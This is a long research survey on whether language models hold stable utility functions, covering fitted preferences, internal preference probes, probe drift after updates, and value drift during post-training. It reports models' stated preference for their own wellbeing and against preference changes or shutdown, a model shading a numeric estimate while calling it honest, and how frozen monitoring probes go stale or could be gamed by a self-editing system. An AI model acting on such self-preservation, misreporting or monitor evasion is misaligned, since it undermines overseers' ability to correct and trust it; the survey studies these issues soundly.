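Some of the fitted values were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives from different countries, fitted a curve *U*(*N*) = *a* · ln *N* + *b* for each country, and calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as one life from another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. The model's own wellbeing also had a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. Asking the model directly about such preferences might produce a denial.

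The models also had preferences about changes to their own preferences. Mazeika and colleagues asked them about hypothetical futures in which their ranking of two outcomes had flipped. In larger models, dislike of a flip tended to grow more with the utility gap between the two outcomes. This resembles the chess program that refused a new utility function, but the models were only answering questions. Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

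### How good the summary is

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the basic result with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes concerned lives saved in different countries and among followers of different religions, animals saved, and government policies. The fitted utility functions predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and the worst of the 28 fits scored 0.889.

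Predicting more choices of the same kind is a fairly easy test, however. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested what happens when an outcome gradually improves or worsens. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from the 2025 study and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. Each outcome and its six variants formed a seven-step ladder, and they kept 100 ladders after checking for ambiguity. They then compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, asking each question 20 times.

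The main score is the share of ladder-and-statement combinations in which the model chose each step at least as often as the one below it. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90 would fail because of the small dip from 0.50 to 0.48. The average score across 16 model configurations was 59.5%, and the highest was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on. GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 41.3%, although it picked the better of two steps 99% of the time in direct comparisons. Its choices between steps and outside statements therefore contradicted its own ranking of the steps.

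Larger models weren't reliably more coherent on this test. GPT-5.4 scored lower than the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, with or without reasoning. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Scores were highest for ladders about life and species and lowest for religion and personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models may be reproducing real disagreements in the text they learned from.

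The score is harsh because a ladder has six upward steps and one reversal is enough to fail. If reversals were independent, a model that got each step right 92% of the time would pass only about 60% of combinations, so the average score is compatible with a function that predicts most choices well. A simple statistical model that used the position on the ladder predicted held-out choices far better than chance. The score is also lenient, since a model that always chose the outside statement would pass because the ladder statements would have a win rate of zero at every step. This may have helped Opus 4.6, whose average win rates were notably flat.

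*LLMs Contain Multitudes* tests whether models' preferences stay stable when the task changes. Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to make forced choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and with no writing task. Across 50 outcomes, the broad ranking of categories stayed the same, but the order within categories changed considerably. The exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Rewording the question or changing the randomness of the answers had much smaller effects.

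Exchange rates are especially sensitive to small changes in *b* because the utility curve is logarithmic. If *a* is 1, ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life when the two countries' values of *b* differ by ln 10, or about 2.3. Increasing that difference by only 0.9 raises the rate to about 25. So the claim that a model values one nationality ten times as much as another is much less secure than the claim that it ranks one above the other.

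A utility function fitted to answers given without a task describes one context among many, and that context is not neutral. When Trhlik and colleagues asked five models to compare countries, all five leaned further towards rich countries without a task than they did on average across the contexts. A defender of stable values could object that a model writing a Reddit post is partly imitating other people, and the video script did require the model to speak as the user, but most deployed models work inside some task.

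In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) examined trade-offs that concern the model itself. In their game, the model chooses 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points, and is told to get as many points as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown or reduced computing power, whose intensity ranges from 0 to 10. A sixth version offers free time for choosing 2. The experimenters ran each of eight models 50 times at every intensity.

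Of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, 26 showed no trade-off, 17 a weak or irregular one, and only 5 a clear one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk of deletion for the extra point up to intensity 4 and refused it from about 5 upwards. Claude Opus 4.1 refused any risk of deletion but ignored most of the other penalties. GPT-4o responded to all six scenarios, but in five of them its choices didn't change steadily with intensity.

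Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that these systems lack unified preferences. The irregular responses support that conclusion, but the 26 cases without a trade-off don't. The game can show whether a model cares about a penalty, but a model that doesn't care can still have coherent preferences. For example, a model that gave no weight to shutdown and followed the instruction to collect points would choose 3 every time, and a very simple utility function would describe its choices perfectly.

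Together, these experiments support the summary as an approximation within one context and one style of question. They don't support a single set of numbers that holds across contexts, and the evidence is weakest for precise exchange rates.

### Whether the network computes it

A utility function could summarise a model's choices even if nothing inside the network corresponded to it. Mazeika and colleagues looked for an internal counterpart by training probes to predict each outcome's utility from the network's activity as it processed the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. But a probe might detect a feature that only correlates with preference, such as the topic of the text, and the network might not use what the probe detects.

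Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested both possibilities. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out, and fitted utilities for thousands of tasks. They then trained a linear probe, which scores each task with a weighted sum of the network's activity. Its scores correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. The correlations stayed above 0.8 for topics absent from the probe's training and were higher than those of a similar probe that could use only an outside model's encoding of the text.

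To test whether the network used this information, the researchers added the probe's pattern to Gemma's activity at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The probability that Gemma chose a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the direction and strength of the change. A random pattern of the same strength had no effect. The same method didn't produce a comparable effect in Qwen, perhaps because its architecture is different.

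Gemma therefore seems to compute something like an evaluation and use it to choose. But the evaluation depends on the character the model is playing. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when the prompt told Gemma to play an evil character. The fitted utilities of the evil character and the ordinary assistant had a correlation of −0.15. Even so, the probe, which Gilg and colleagues had trained on the assistant, weakly predicted the evil character's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24.

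This suggests that Gemma uses partly shared machinery to represent how good a task is for whichever character is active. A fixed utility function would keep its values when the character changed. The finding also concerns which task to do next, so it doesn't show that Gemma computes a utility for states of the world, as the agents in the theorems do. Gilg and colleagues add that other, unrelated patterns also track preferences, so the network might encode them elsewhere too.

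### Whether the function guides action

A model could rank outcomes consistently when asked and ignore the ranking the rest of the time. Mazeika and colleagues began to test this with open-ended questions, such as which painting from a Boston museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But these are still questions about what the model would choose, only without a list of options.

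Zhou and Ackerman used the fitted utilities as incentives. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's work won. The promised outcome was near the top of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and near the bottom in the other. Three language-model judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcomes.

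The experimenters made other comparisons with the same tasks and a similar judging procedure, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| Comparison | How often the work from the first condition won | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
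| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The promised outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the essays, even when the gap in utility was large. An offer to save 1,000 lives didn't lead to better work than no offer. Letting the models reason before writing didn't change this result. The models could have done better, since the plea for effort did improve their essays.

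Zhou and Ackerman infer that these methods are not finding desires that motivate the models, and that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. The experiment supports the first inference well for this kind of incentive, but the models may not have treated an imaginary sponsor's promise as real. The last row of the table also shows that consequences can affect the models' work, which was worse when success would bring about harmful outcomes. Post-training had probably taught the models to avoid these outcomes.

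*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that values can affect behaviour. In one experiment, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet that sends money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The side that helps the good cause varies between prompts, and most of the models shifted their estimates towards it.

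In one example, the good cause would receive the money if Claude Opus 4.6 gave a figure of 40 million or less. A summary of the model's reasoning shows it starting at 54 million and lowering the number in stages. It called 48 million "my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed", but finally answered 36 million. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude is meant to be honest, yet here it described its answer as honest when it wasn't being honest. Keeping the constitution the same therefore can't guarantee that the model's conduct will stay the same.

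In another experiment, users asked a model to choose at random between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5 favoured the activities it had rated more highly in separate conversations, and the correlation between rating and frequency of choice was 0.82. When the model could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlation was close to zero. The model might have been trying to choose what was best for the user, since its ratings of the user's welfare predicted the choices almost as well. Betley and colleagues found that the activity ratings were usually the better predictor across the models they tested, but they couldn't rule out that the models were choosing for the user's benefit.

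These results don't necessarily conflict with the failed incentives. The answer about giraffes directly decides which cause gets the money, so giving it is close to making a forced choice. With an essay, the model's preferences can matter only if it connects the quality of its writing with the sponsor's later spending. Preferences may therefore influence an answer that selects an outcome, without leading the model to work towards that outcome in other ways. An exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues complicates this explanation, because models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

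Values thus guide some of what models do, but the evidence is far from showing that a model pursues one utility function in everything it does. Betley and colleagues don't claim that the models pursue these values outside the tests, and many of the biases were small. They also inferred some of the values from the biased answers, without fitting a utility function first. The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted therefore remains mainly a description of how a model answers questions about its preferences.

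### The same model after an update

Nobody seems to have fitted a utility function to one model and then refitted it after each of several updates. The trends in *Utility Engineering* come from comparing models of different sizes, so they can't show how any one model's utilities change as its developers keep training it.

Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, whose members they based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, including in situations outside the training. This suggests that training can move a model's fitted utility function in a chosen direction, but it doesn't show whether the change would survive later training for another purpose, such as better coding.

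A study of successive updates would have to separate the effect of the new weights from the effect of context. Exchange rates can more than double when the model is writing something different, even if its weights haven't changed. Experimenters would therefore need to repeat the same choices in several contexts after every update, which takes many questions. Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million decisions for five models, about 240,000 each, which would be hard to repeat for a model that changes as often as Composer.

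They would also have to compare the functions themselves. Two versions of a model could each have a utility function that predicts its choices with 94% accuracy, yet the two functions could rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

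## Reading an objective from representations that move

Instead of inferring a model's objective from its choices, a designer could write the objective in terms of the network's own concepts. Let *h* be the network's internal activity at some layer, which is a list of numbers. The utility function is then a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant:

*U* = *w*·*h* + *c*

Gilg and colleagues fitted a preference probe of this form to Gemma. Such a function could refer to the network's concept of honesty, for example, without anyone defining honesty in words. But further training can change how the network encodes honesty while *w* and *c* stay the same.

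### The same content in a new code

Suppose the change is an affine map, which is a linear transformation followed by a shift. Content that used to produce the activity *h* now produces

*h*′ = *Ah* + *b*,

where *A* is an invertible matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. To get the old utility from the new activity, we solve for *h* and substitute:

*U* = *w*·*A*⁻¹(*h*′ − *b*) + *c* = *w*′·*h*′ + *c*′, with *w*′ = *A*⁻ᵀ*w* and *c*′ = *c* − *w*′·*b*.

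Here *A*⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of *A*. Without this correction, the old *w* and *c* will usually score something else.

Suppose the activity consists of two numbers, the honesty of an answer and its length, and the designer values only honesty. Then *w* = (1, 0) and *c* = 0, and an answer with honesty 3 and length 2 scores 3. Training then rotates the representation by 90°, so that (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*). The same answer now produces (−2, 3), which the old function scores as −2. An answer of the same length with honesty 0 produces (−2, 0), which also scores −2. The score no longer depends on honesty and is higher for shorter answers.

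The correct reading is *w*′ = (0, 1), which gives 3 again. If training also adds 4 to the second number, the activity becomes (−2, 7), and *c*′ = −4 brings the score back to 3.

Other changes mix the two quantities. If the new code is (*x* + *y*, *y*), the correct *w*′ is (1, −1), which subtracts the length from the first number. But if the new code is (*y*, *y*), the matrix has no inverse and the code no longer records the answer's honesty, so no *w*′ can recover it.

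An agent that tried to protect its goal by keeping *w* and *c* fixed would therefore lose that goal, because the numbers have to change to keep the same meaning.

Ordinary training does little to keep the code fixed, because it scores the network's outputs, and later layers can in principle reverse whatever an earlier layer does to the code, leaving those outputs unchanged. There is also a theoretical reason to expect that a suitable *w*′ exists. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves, for a broad family of models and sufficiently diverse data, that two models with the same output distribution have representations that differ only by an invertible linear map. However, as the version of the theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) makes explicit, the two models' likelihoods must be exactly equal. Developers update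 a model to change its outputs, so whether an affine map is good enough has to be tested experimentally.

### How often old readings fail

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested very small language models, with eight layers and 256 numbers in each activity vector. The models learned from 120,000 synthetic stories, which a program made by filling template slots such as a character's name, a place and an object, so Dingeto knew exactly what each story contained. After 1,500 further training steps, probes that had read these slots from the models' activity performed close to chance.

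The information that the probes were trained to detect was still there. Dingeto collected about 7,000 pairs of activity vectors, each pair produced by the same input, and fitted an affine map between the two codes. This restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Three cases involved stale probes, and the other six involved applying a probe from one model to another that had started from different random weights. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost performance. Recovering nearly all of it required an additional non-rotational change in 16 to 64 dimensions.

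The map is easy to fit because these models are small. Each number the map produces depends on 257 unknowns, so 7,000 pairs are plenty. A model with 8,000 numbers in each vector would need more pairs or a more restricted map.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), a concurrent paper, reports similar drift in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan studied probes that developers use to flag problems such as harmful requests and personal information, but a probe used as part of an objective would degrade in the same way. The probes were measured by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning with small adapters, AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, caused a drop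 that large in only 1% to 3% of cases.

Some concepts were much more fragile than others. Drops of that size affected 57% of the cases for personal information but only 8% for a probe that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the information the probes relied on had mostly survived. Realignment without labels repaired all 111 stale cases that Duan tried it on, by a lenient standard that required recovering only half the lost AUC. For harmfulness and personal information, the recovery was nearly complete.

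The constant *c* can fail even when *w* still works. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with another public version and kept the probe and threshold. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false alarm rate at least doubled or at least halved. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before, with AUC changing by less than 0.006 in every comparison.

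An agent that only compares outcomes with one another can ignore this kind of error, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change its choices. The error matters if the agent compares a score with a fixed standard, such as acting only when *U* is above zero, or with scores from before the update. Realignment didn't reliably fix it. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with the more flexible of two maps, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. Rescoring a stored set of harmless prompts and choosing a new threshold did work.

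The kind of training also seems to matter. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares one probe's direction *w* across the training stages of the Olmo models. Once post-training had begun, the direction moved less than 4° between stages (a cosine of at least 0.998). The base models' directions were about 44° away in the 7-billion-weight model and 34° away in the 32-billion one. Taking the reading after post-training has started might therefore help, but it does not always keep a probe from going stale, since later fine-tuning made many of the probes stale in Duan's models, which had already been through post-training.

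There is little evidence about preferences in particular. Gilg and colleagues found that preference probes partly carried over between versions of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to play different characters. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how accurate one reading remains over a long series of updates.

### Where the updates go

How far a representation moves depends on which part of the system learns the new material. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) compared three options in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 125 billion weights and a separate n-gram memory, which is a huge table where the model looks up learned vectors for the last two or three tokens.

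The model learned to inflect words in seven languages, one per round, from Northern Sami to Amharic. One version trained a single LoRA adapter throughout. Another trained a new adapter in each round and merged it into the weights. The last could change only the table rows that the training text looked up. After each round, Wu gave the model the same mathematics problems and measured how far its final-layer activity had moved from the original, as a percentage of the original vectors' length:

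| Where the new learning went | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 46% | 75% | 67% | 97% |
| A new adapter each round, merged | 45% | 52% | 76% | 64% |
| N-gram memory | 25% | 25% | 26% | 26% |

By the end, the average cosine between the old and new vectors was 0.45 (an angle of about 63°) with the shared adapter and 0.97 (about 15°) with the n-gram memory. The table kept changing in every round, but on mathematics the later changes largely cancelled the earlier ones.

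The memory gave no such protection to what the model had just learned. Wu also measured how far the activity for each language moved after the round that taught it. The average was 39% with the n-gram memory, 38% with the shared adapter and 30% with merged adapters. Training on later languages had rewritten some of the memory rows that earlier ones used, including rows for the chat format that every example shared. An objective that referred to a concept the model learned after release could therefore drift as much in the memory as in an adapter. The model also learned less with the memory, getting 57% of test words correct at the end, compared with 66% and 69% with the two adapter methods.

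A model's representations can move a long way without its performance getting worse. The version with merged adapters solved 73% of the mathematics problems, up from 55% before any training, even though its activity had moved by 64%. The shared adapter's score fell to 25%, apparently in large part because the scoring program could no longer read many of its final answers. For a fixed utility function, the error is *w*·(*h*′ − *h*), so movement at right angles to *w* does no harm, but even a small movement along *w* can matter a great deal. Wu's percentages don't distinguish between these two kinds of movement, and they come from a single run with one order of languages.

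The percentages also depend on the measure. *The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) compared 23 base models with their instruction-trained versions and found an average change of 25% by a measure based on the distances between inputs, but 13% by CKA, a widely used measure of similarity. CKA ignores rotations, so it would show no change in the two-dimensional example, even though the utility function there could no longer detect what it was meant to measure.

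Another safeguard is to make updates removable. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) left the original table untouched and wrote new material into a separate patch. Deleting the patch restores the original model exactly, so any reading taken from that model works again. Drift on the learned languages was about 18%, less than half of what it had been. But drift on general inputs rose from 21% to 33%, and the model finished slightly worse at the learned languages than it started.

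### What realignment can't settle

Realignment recovers access to what a network stores, but it can't establish that the stored content is still right. In the earlier example, where an update turned (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *y*), the network may have adopted a new code for honesty and length, or it may have kept the old code and started scoring longer answers as more honest. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the fitted map is too, and *w*′ = (1, −1) removes the effect of length either way.

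Realignment gives the right result if the network has picked up a bias towards long answers. But if the network has learned that longer answers really are more honest, because they leave less out, realignment removes a correction. It also preserves any mistakes in the original reading, because it uses the old activity as the standard.

Someone therefore has to confirm that the matched examples have kept their meaning. Dingeto's method doesn't need anyone to label which stories mention a forest, but it relies on a story about a forest still being about a forest after the update. That assumption is safe for words in a template. For a utility function, the examples would have to be outcomes whose value hasn't changed, and which outcomes those are may be in dispute. Like de Blanc's map between ontologies, an affine map takes no account of why anyone valued the content.

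Using anchors avoids fitting a map, but someone still has to choose the examples. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each activity vector by its similarity to the vectors of chosen anchor examples. If the whole code rotates, re-encoding the anchors with the new model rotates them too, so the similarities stay the same. Shire and Kim report that after Qwen2.5-7B was trained to refuse certain requests, probes that used anchors across several layers lost only 0.1 to 1.2 points of AUC on average, while ordinary probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points. Stretching the code or mixing its quantities would still change the similarities.

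The examples also have to cover the contexts the system will work in, because representations can shift without any training. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end. The change mostly affects the subjects under discussion, while generic information stays much the same. A map fitted to isolated prompts could therefore fail late in a conversation about something the objective assigns value to.

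Even an accurate reading of a model's representations may reveal little about what the model does. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on code. The model's accuracy on a recall task fell from 59% to 51%, while newly fitted probes showed no clear change in how well they could read the relevant information. *Represented but misread* (2026), which covers open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, likewise concludes that post-training changes how models read out what they represent. A network could similarly keep a perfectly readable concept of honesty while its outputs depend on that concept less.

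### Training the model to stay readable

Dingeto's alternative is to train the model itself to keep chosen content readable. The method is RECAP, short for Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors. It attaches linear predictors, or heads, to one layer of the network. Each head tries to predict a chosen piece of content from *h*, and training adjusts the model and the heads together to reduce

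(error in predicting text) + λ · (error of the heads),

where λ sets how much readability counts. The correct answers for the heads come from outside the model, for instance from a program that checks which words a passage contains. For an objective, this changes what has to stay fixed. The network can go on changing its code, and *w* can follow, as long as the correct answers stay the same.

In the synthetic-story models, newly fitted probes read the chosen content perfectly. The models' error in predicting text rose by 0.001 nats, which means that they typically gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability.

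Dingeto also tried RECAP on Pythia-160M, an openly available model with 160 million weights. The heads were trained to predict which of 64 chosen words had appeared in the recent text. New probes then detected the words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. RECAP increased the model's prediction loss by 0.010 nats, which was too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats, which means 13% to 18% less probability for the correct token and would be a large drop for a commercial model.

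The heads can also reach a low error without making anything readable. In the first attempt with 512 words, they did so by always predicting that a word was absent, which was usually true. Dingeto discovered this by testing with new probes instead of relying on the heads' error, and fixed it by giving more weight to the rarer cases where a word was present. Words outside the chosen list became no easier to read.

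RECAP has to continue for as long as the model learns. When Dingeto continued training Pythia without the heads, most of the gain disappeared within 250 steps, even for newly fitted probes. Realigning an old probe couldn't have helped, because an old probe combined with an affine map is another linear probe. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved most of the gain. For a system like Composer, the heads would have to be part of every update.

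These tests are far from the intended use. Pythia-160M is nearly 800 times smaller than the model in Wu's experiments, and most of the Pythia results come from a single run. A program can check whether a word occurs in a passage but not whether an outcome is good, so heads for a utility function would have to learn from people's judgments and would inherit their errors. Dingeto also acknowledges that RECAP concerns what a network stores, not what it uses. Intervening on the activity at the chosen layer barely changed the model's behaviour.

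### Training on the reading itself

In the experiments on stale probes, the code moved as a side effect of training for something else. If developers instead train a system to score well on *U*, training can raise the score by changing what the system does, or by changing how the network encodes it while *w* stays fixed. For example, a shift *b* in the direction of *w* raises every score by *w*·*b* without improving what the system does.

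*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines this problem for harmlessness and honesty, in models with 7 to 14 billion weights. It compares probes that stay frozen during fine-tuning with probes that the researchers keep updating or retrain from scratch. Frozen probes soon stopped tracking behaviour, so the models' probe scores improved much more than their behaviour. Continually updated probes led to better behaviour, and new probes could still detect these properties afterwards.

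This counts against a blanket rule that developers should never train on internal readings. Updating the probe helps because it keeps up with changes in the model's encoding, so changing the encoding alone gives the model no lasting advantage. But every update depends on labelled examples, and the reading can only be as good as those labels. People mostly agree on the labels for harmful requests, whereas for a general utility function they would have to label the value of outcomes, including kinds nobody had considered when training began.

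A system that could edit its own weights might exploit the same weakness deliberately. If its utility function is *U* as written, it could change its own activity to raise *w*·*h*, which would amount to a delusion box inside the network. An agent that valued honesty itself would have a reason to correct *w* and *c* whenever its representations changed, but it would need a way to recognise honesty that didn't depend on the old *w* and *c*.

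## Value drift when the weights are updated

Training can greatly change how a network encodes information without changing what the network does. To check whether an update has changed a model's preferences, researchers usually ask it the same questions before and after the update and compare the answers. If the answers show different preferences, the model's values have drifted, whether or not anyone intended the change.

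### Measuring drift by stance

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances language models expressed on contested topics during post-training. They started with 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries, removed purely factual questions, such as those asking for the current immigration rate, and sorted the rest into 11 topics. They used 50 questions from each topic to make a test of 550 prompts.

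They saved copies of each model during training, called checkpoints, and had every checkpoint answer each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgments by hand and agreed with 92%. A model's value on a topic *T* is the average of the probabilities over all its answers:

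*v*(*T*) = (support, neutral, oppose)

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these three numbers between two checkpoints. If a model's numbers go from (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the drift is +0.1 for support, 0 for neutrality and −0.1 for opposition. Drift time is the fraction of training completed when a number first comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

### Imitation training and preference training

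Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual first stage of post-training, trains a model to imitate example answers by making those answers more probable. Bhatia and colleagues applied SFT to four base models, which had only learned to predict text. Two were Llama 3 models and two were Qwen 3 models, each with 3 to 8 billion weights. The training data were either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers.

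The models' stances shifted early in training. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 0.38, and that share was near its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. These shifts match the data, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. People use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

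Part of this early drift may come from a model acquiring stances rather than changing them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice opinion questions to three base models in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* The models picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time, so the researchers concluded that these answers give no information about values and excluded them from their analysis. Bhatia and colleagues used open questions, which are easier for a base model, but their baseline may have a similar problem.

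The next stage of post-training uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Bhatia and colleagues tried three methods on two popular datasets. PPO adjusts the language model to earn higher scores from a reward model, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. DPO, or direct preference optimization, learns from the pairs without a reward model. SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO that stops widening the gap between the two answers once the preferred one leads by a set margin.

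They report that these methods changed stances little. That holds for abortion, where support rose by 0.05 to 0.11 depending on the method. It is less convincing for climate change, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. So preference training moved stances less than imitation on WildChat did, but it still moved some of them.

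Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the data limited these methods, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style rather than in the values they expressed. To test this, they generated opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and trained models to prefer one side. When the preferred answers were supportive, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO barely changed it, but weakening its penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances considerably if the preferred and rejected answers express clearly different values. According to Bhatia and colleagues, a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini models found the same broad pattern for safety behaviour, with imitation training producing most of the change.

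### What a stance measure misses

A stance specifies much less than a utility function. Two models could both support immigration and climate action in 80% of their answers, yet make opposite choices when a policy helped one and harmed the other. The measure also averages over questions, so a model that is equally likely to support or oppose every proposal gets the same result as one that always supports half of them and always opposes the rest. A model that had only learned to avoid controversial questions could count as having become more neutral. Bhatia and colleagues suggest something like this for WildChat, since GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers that resembled refusals.

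It also covers only what models say. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) distinguishes a model's stated beliefs from actions that imply a belief, such as making a decision or using a tool. An update could change one without changing the other. Experiments on goals would have to include choices with consequences, which are the ones that matter in a deployed agent.

A model's stance can change while its underlying values stay the same. For example, a model that values preventing harm will start to oppose a particular medicine if it learns that the medicine is dangerous. A stance measure would record this change in belief as drift, although the model still favours the same outcomes.

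### Order and history

Liu and colleagues examined how the order of training stages affects a model's preferences. They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. For each pair of groups, they built 11 sets of training data, with the share of answers from one group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion weights in five ways: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order.

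GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. In this experiment, the model answered each question eight times. The program picked one group's answer as the target, with a probability equal to that group's share of the data. It rewarded the attempts that matched the target. Training then made attempts that scored above the average of the eight more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

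The main measure was the agreement score, *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂), where *n*₁ is the number of the model's answers that match the first group's majority and *n*₂ is the number that match the second's. A score of 0.5 means the model favours neither group. On questions that the training data covered in different wording, all the models exaggerated the imbalance in the data. For the Llama model and the political parties, the score was on average 12 percentage points further from an even split than the data were. The effect remained when Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the answers instead of only the most likely answer. On questions the data didn't cover, the models leaned in the same direction but usually less than the data did. Letting the models reason before they answered reduced the exaggeration.

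The training path affected exaggeration more than the choice of model or survey topic did. Exaggeration was lowest when training ended in GRPO and higher when it ended in DPO or used SFT alone.

The researchers then tried to remove existing preferences. They trained 11 Llama models to have preferences ranging from completely Republican to almost completely Democratic, then varied the data in the final training stage. A second round of SFT could bring every model back to 0.5 with data that were 40% to 60% Democratic. After DPO on balanced data, the models stayed close to their initial preferences. Some models whose training included GRPO could not reach 0.5 with any data mixture.

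The formulas help to explain the difference. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is the right one in a fraction *p* of the examples. The SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A with probability *p*, whatever it did before. DPO instead minimises the average of

−log σ(β · [log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))]),

where π is the model's probability for an answer, π₀ is its probability at the start of the stage, β is a constant and σ turns any number into a probability. The expression in square brackets is the change in the log odds of the chosen answer, and its ideal value for A works out as log(*p*/(1 − *p*))/β. On balanced data, this is zero, so the best thing for the model to do is to keep its old preference.

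With β = 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues used, a model that initially chose A 1% of the time would need training data that favored A about 61% of the time to reach an even split. The same data would take a neutral model to 99% A. Real training stops before reaching these ideal values, but the calculation shows how DPO can both preserve an old preference and exaggerate an imbalance in new data.

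GRPO can also fail when all eight attempts at a question give the same answer, because they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens more often as the model's preference for one answer gets stronger, which leaves GRPO fewer chances to correct it. If the model gives one answer 99% of the time, all eight attempts will match in about 92% of groups.

Models with similar final scores could also differ in how stable their preferences were. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that had ended up favouring Democratic answers after two stages and tried to push them the other way. The table shows how often a Democratic answer became a Republican one:

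| Preference after the first stage | Prompt tells the model to give Republican answers | Last weight update partly undone | Further training on Republican answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
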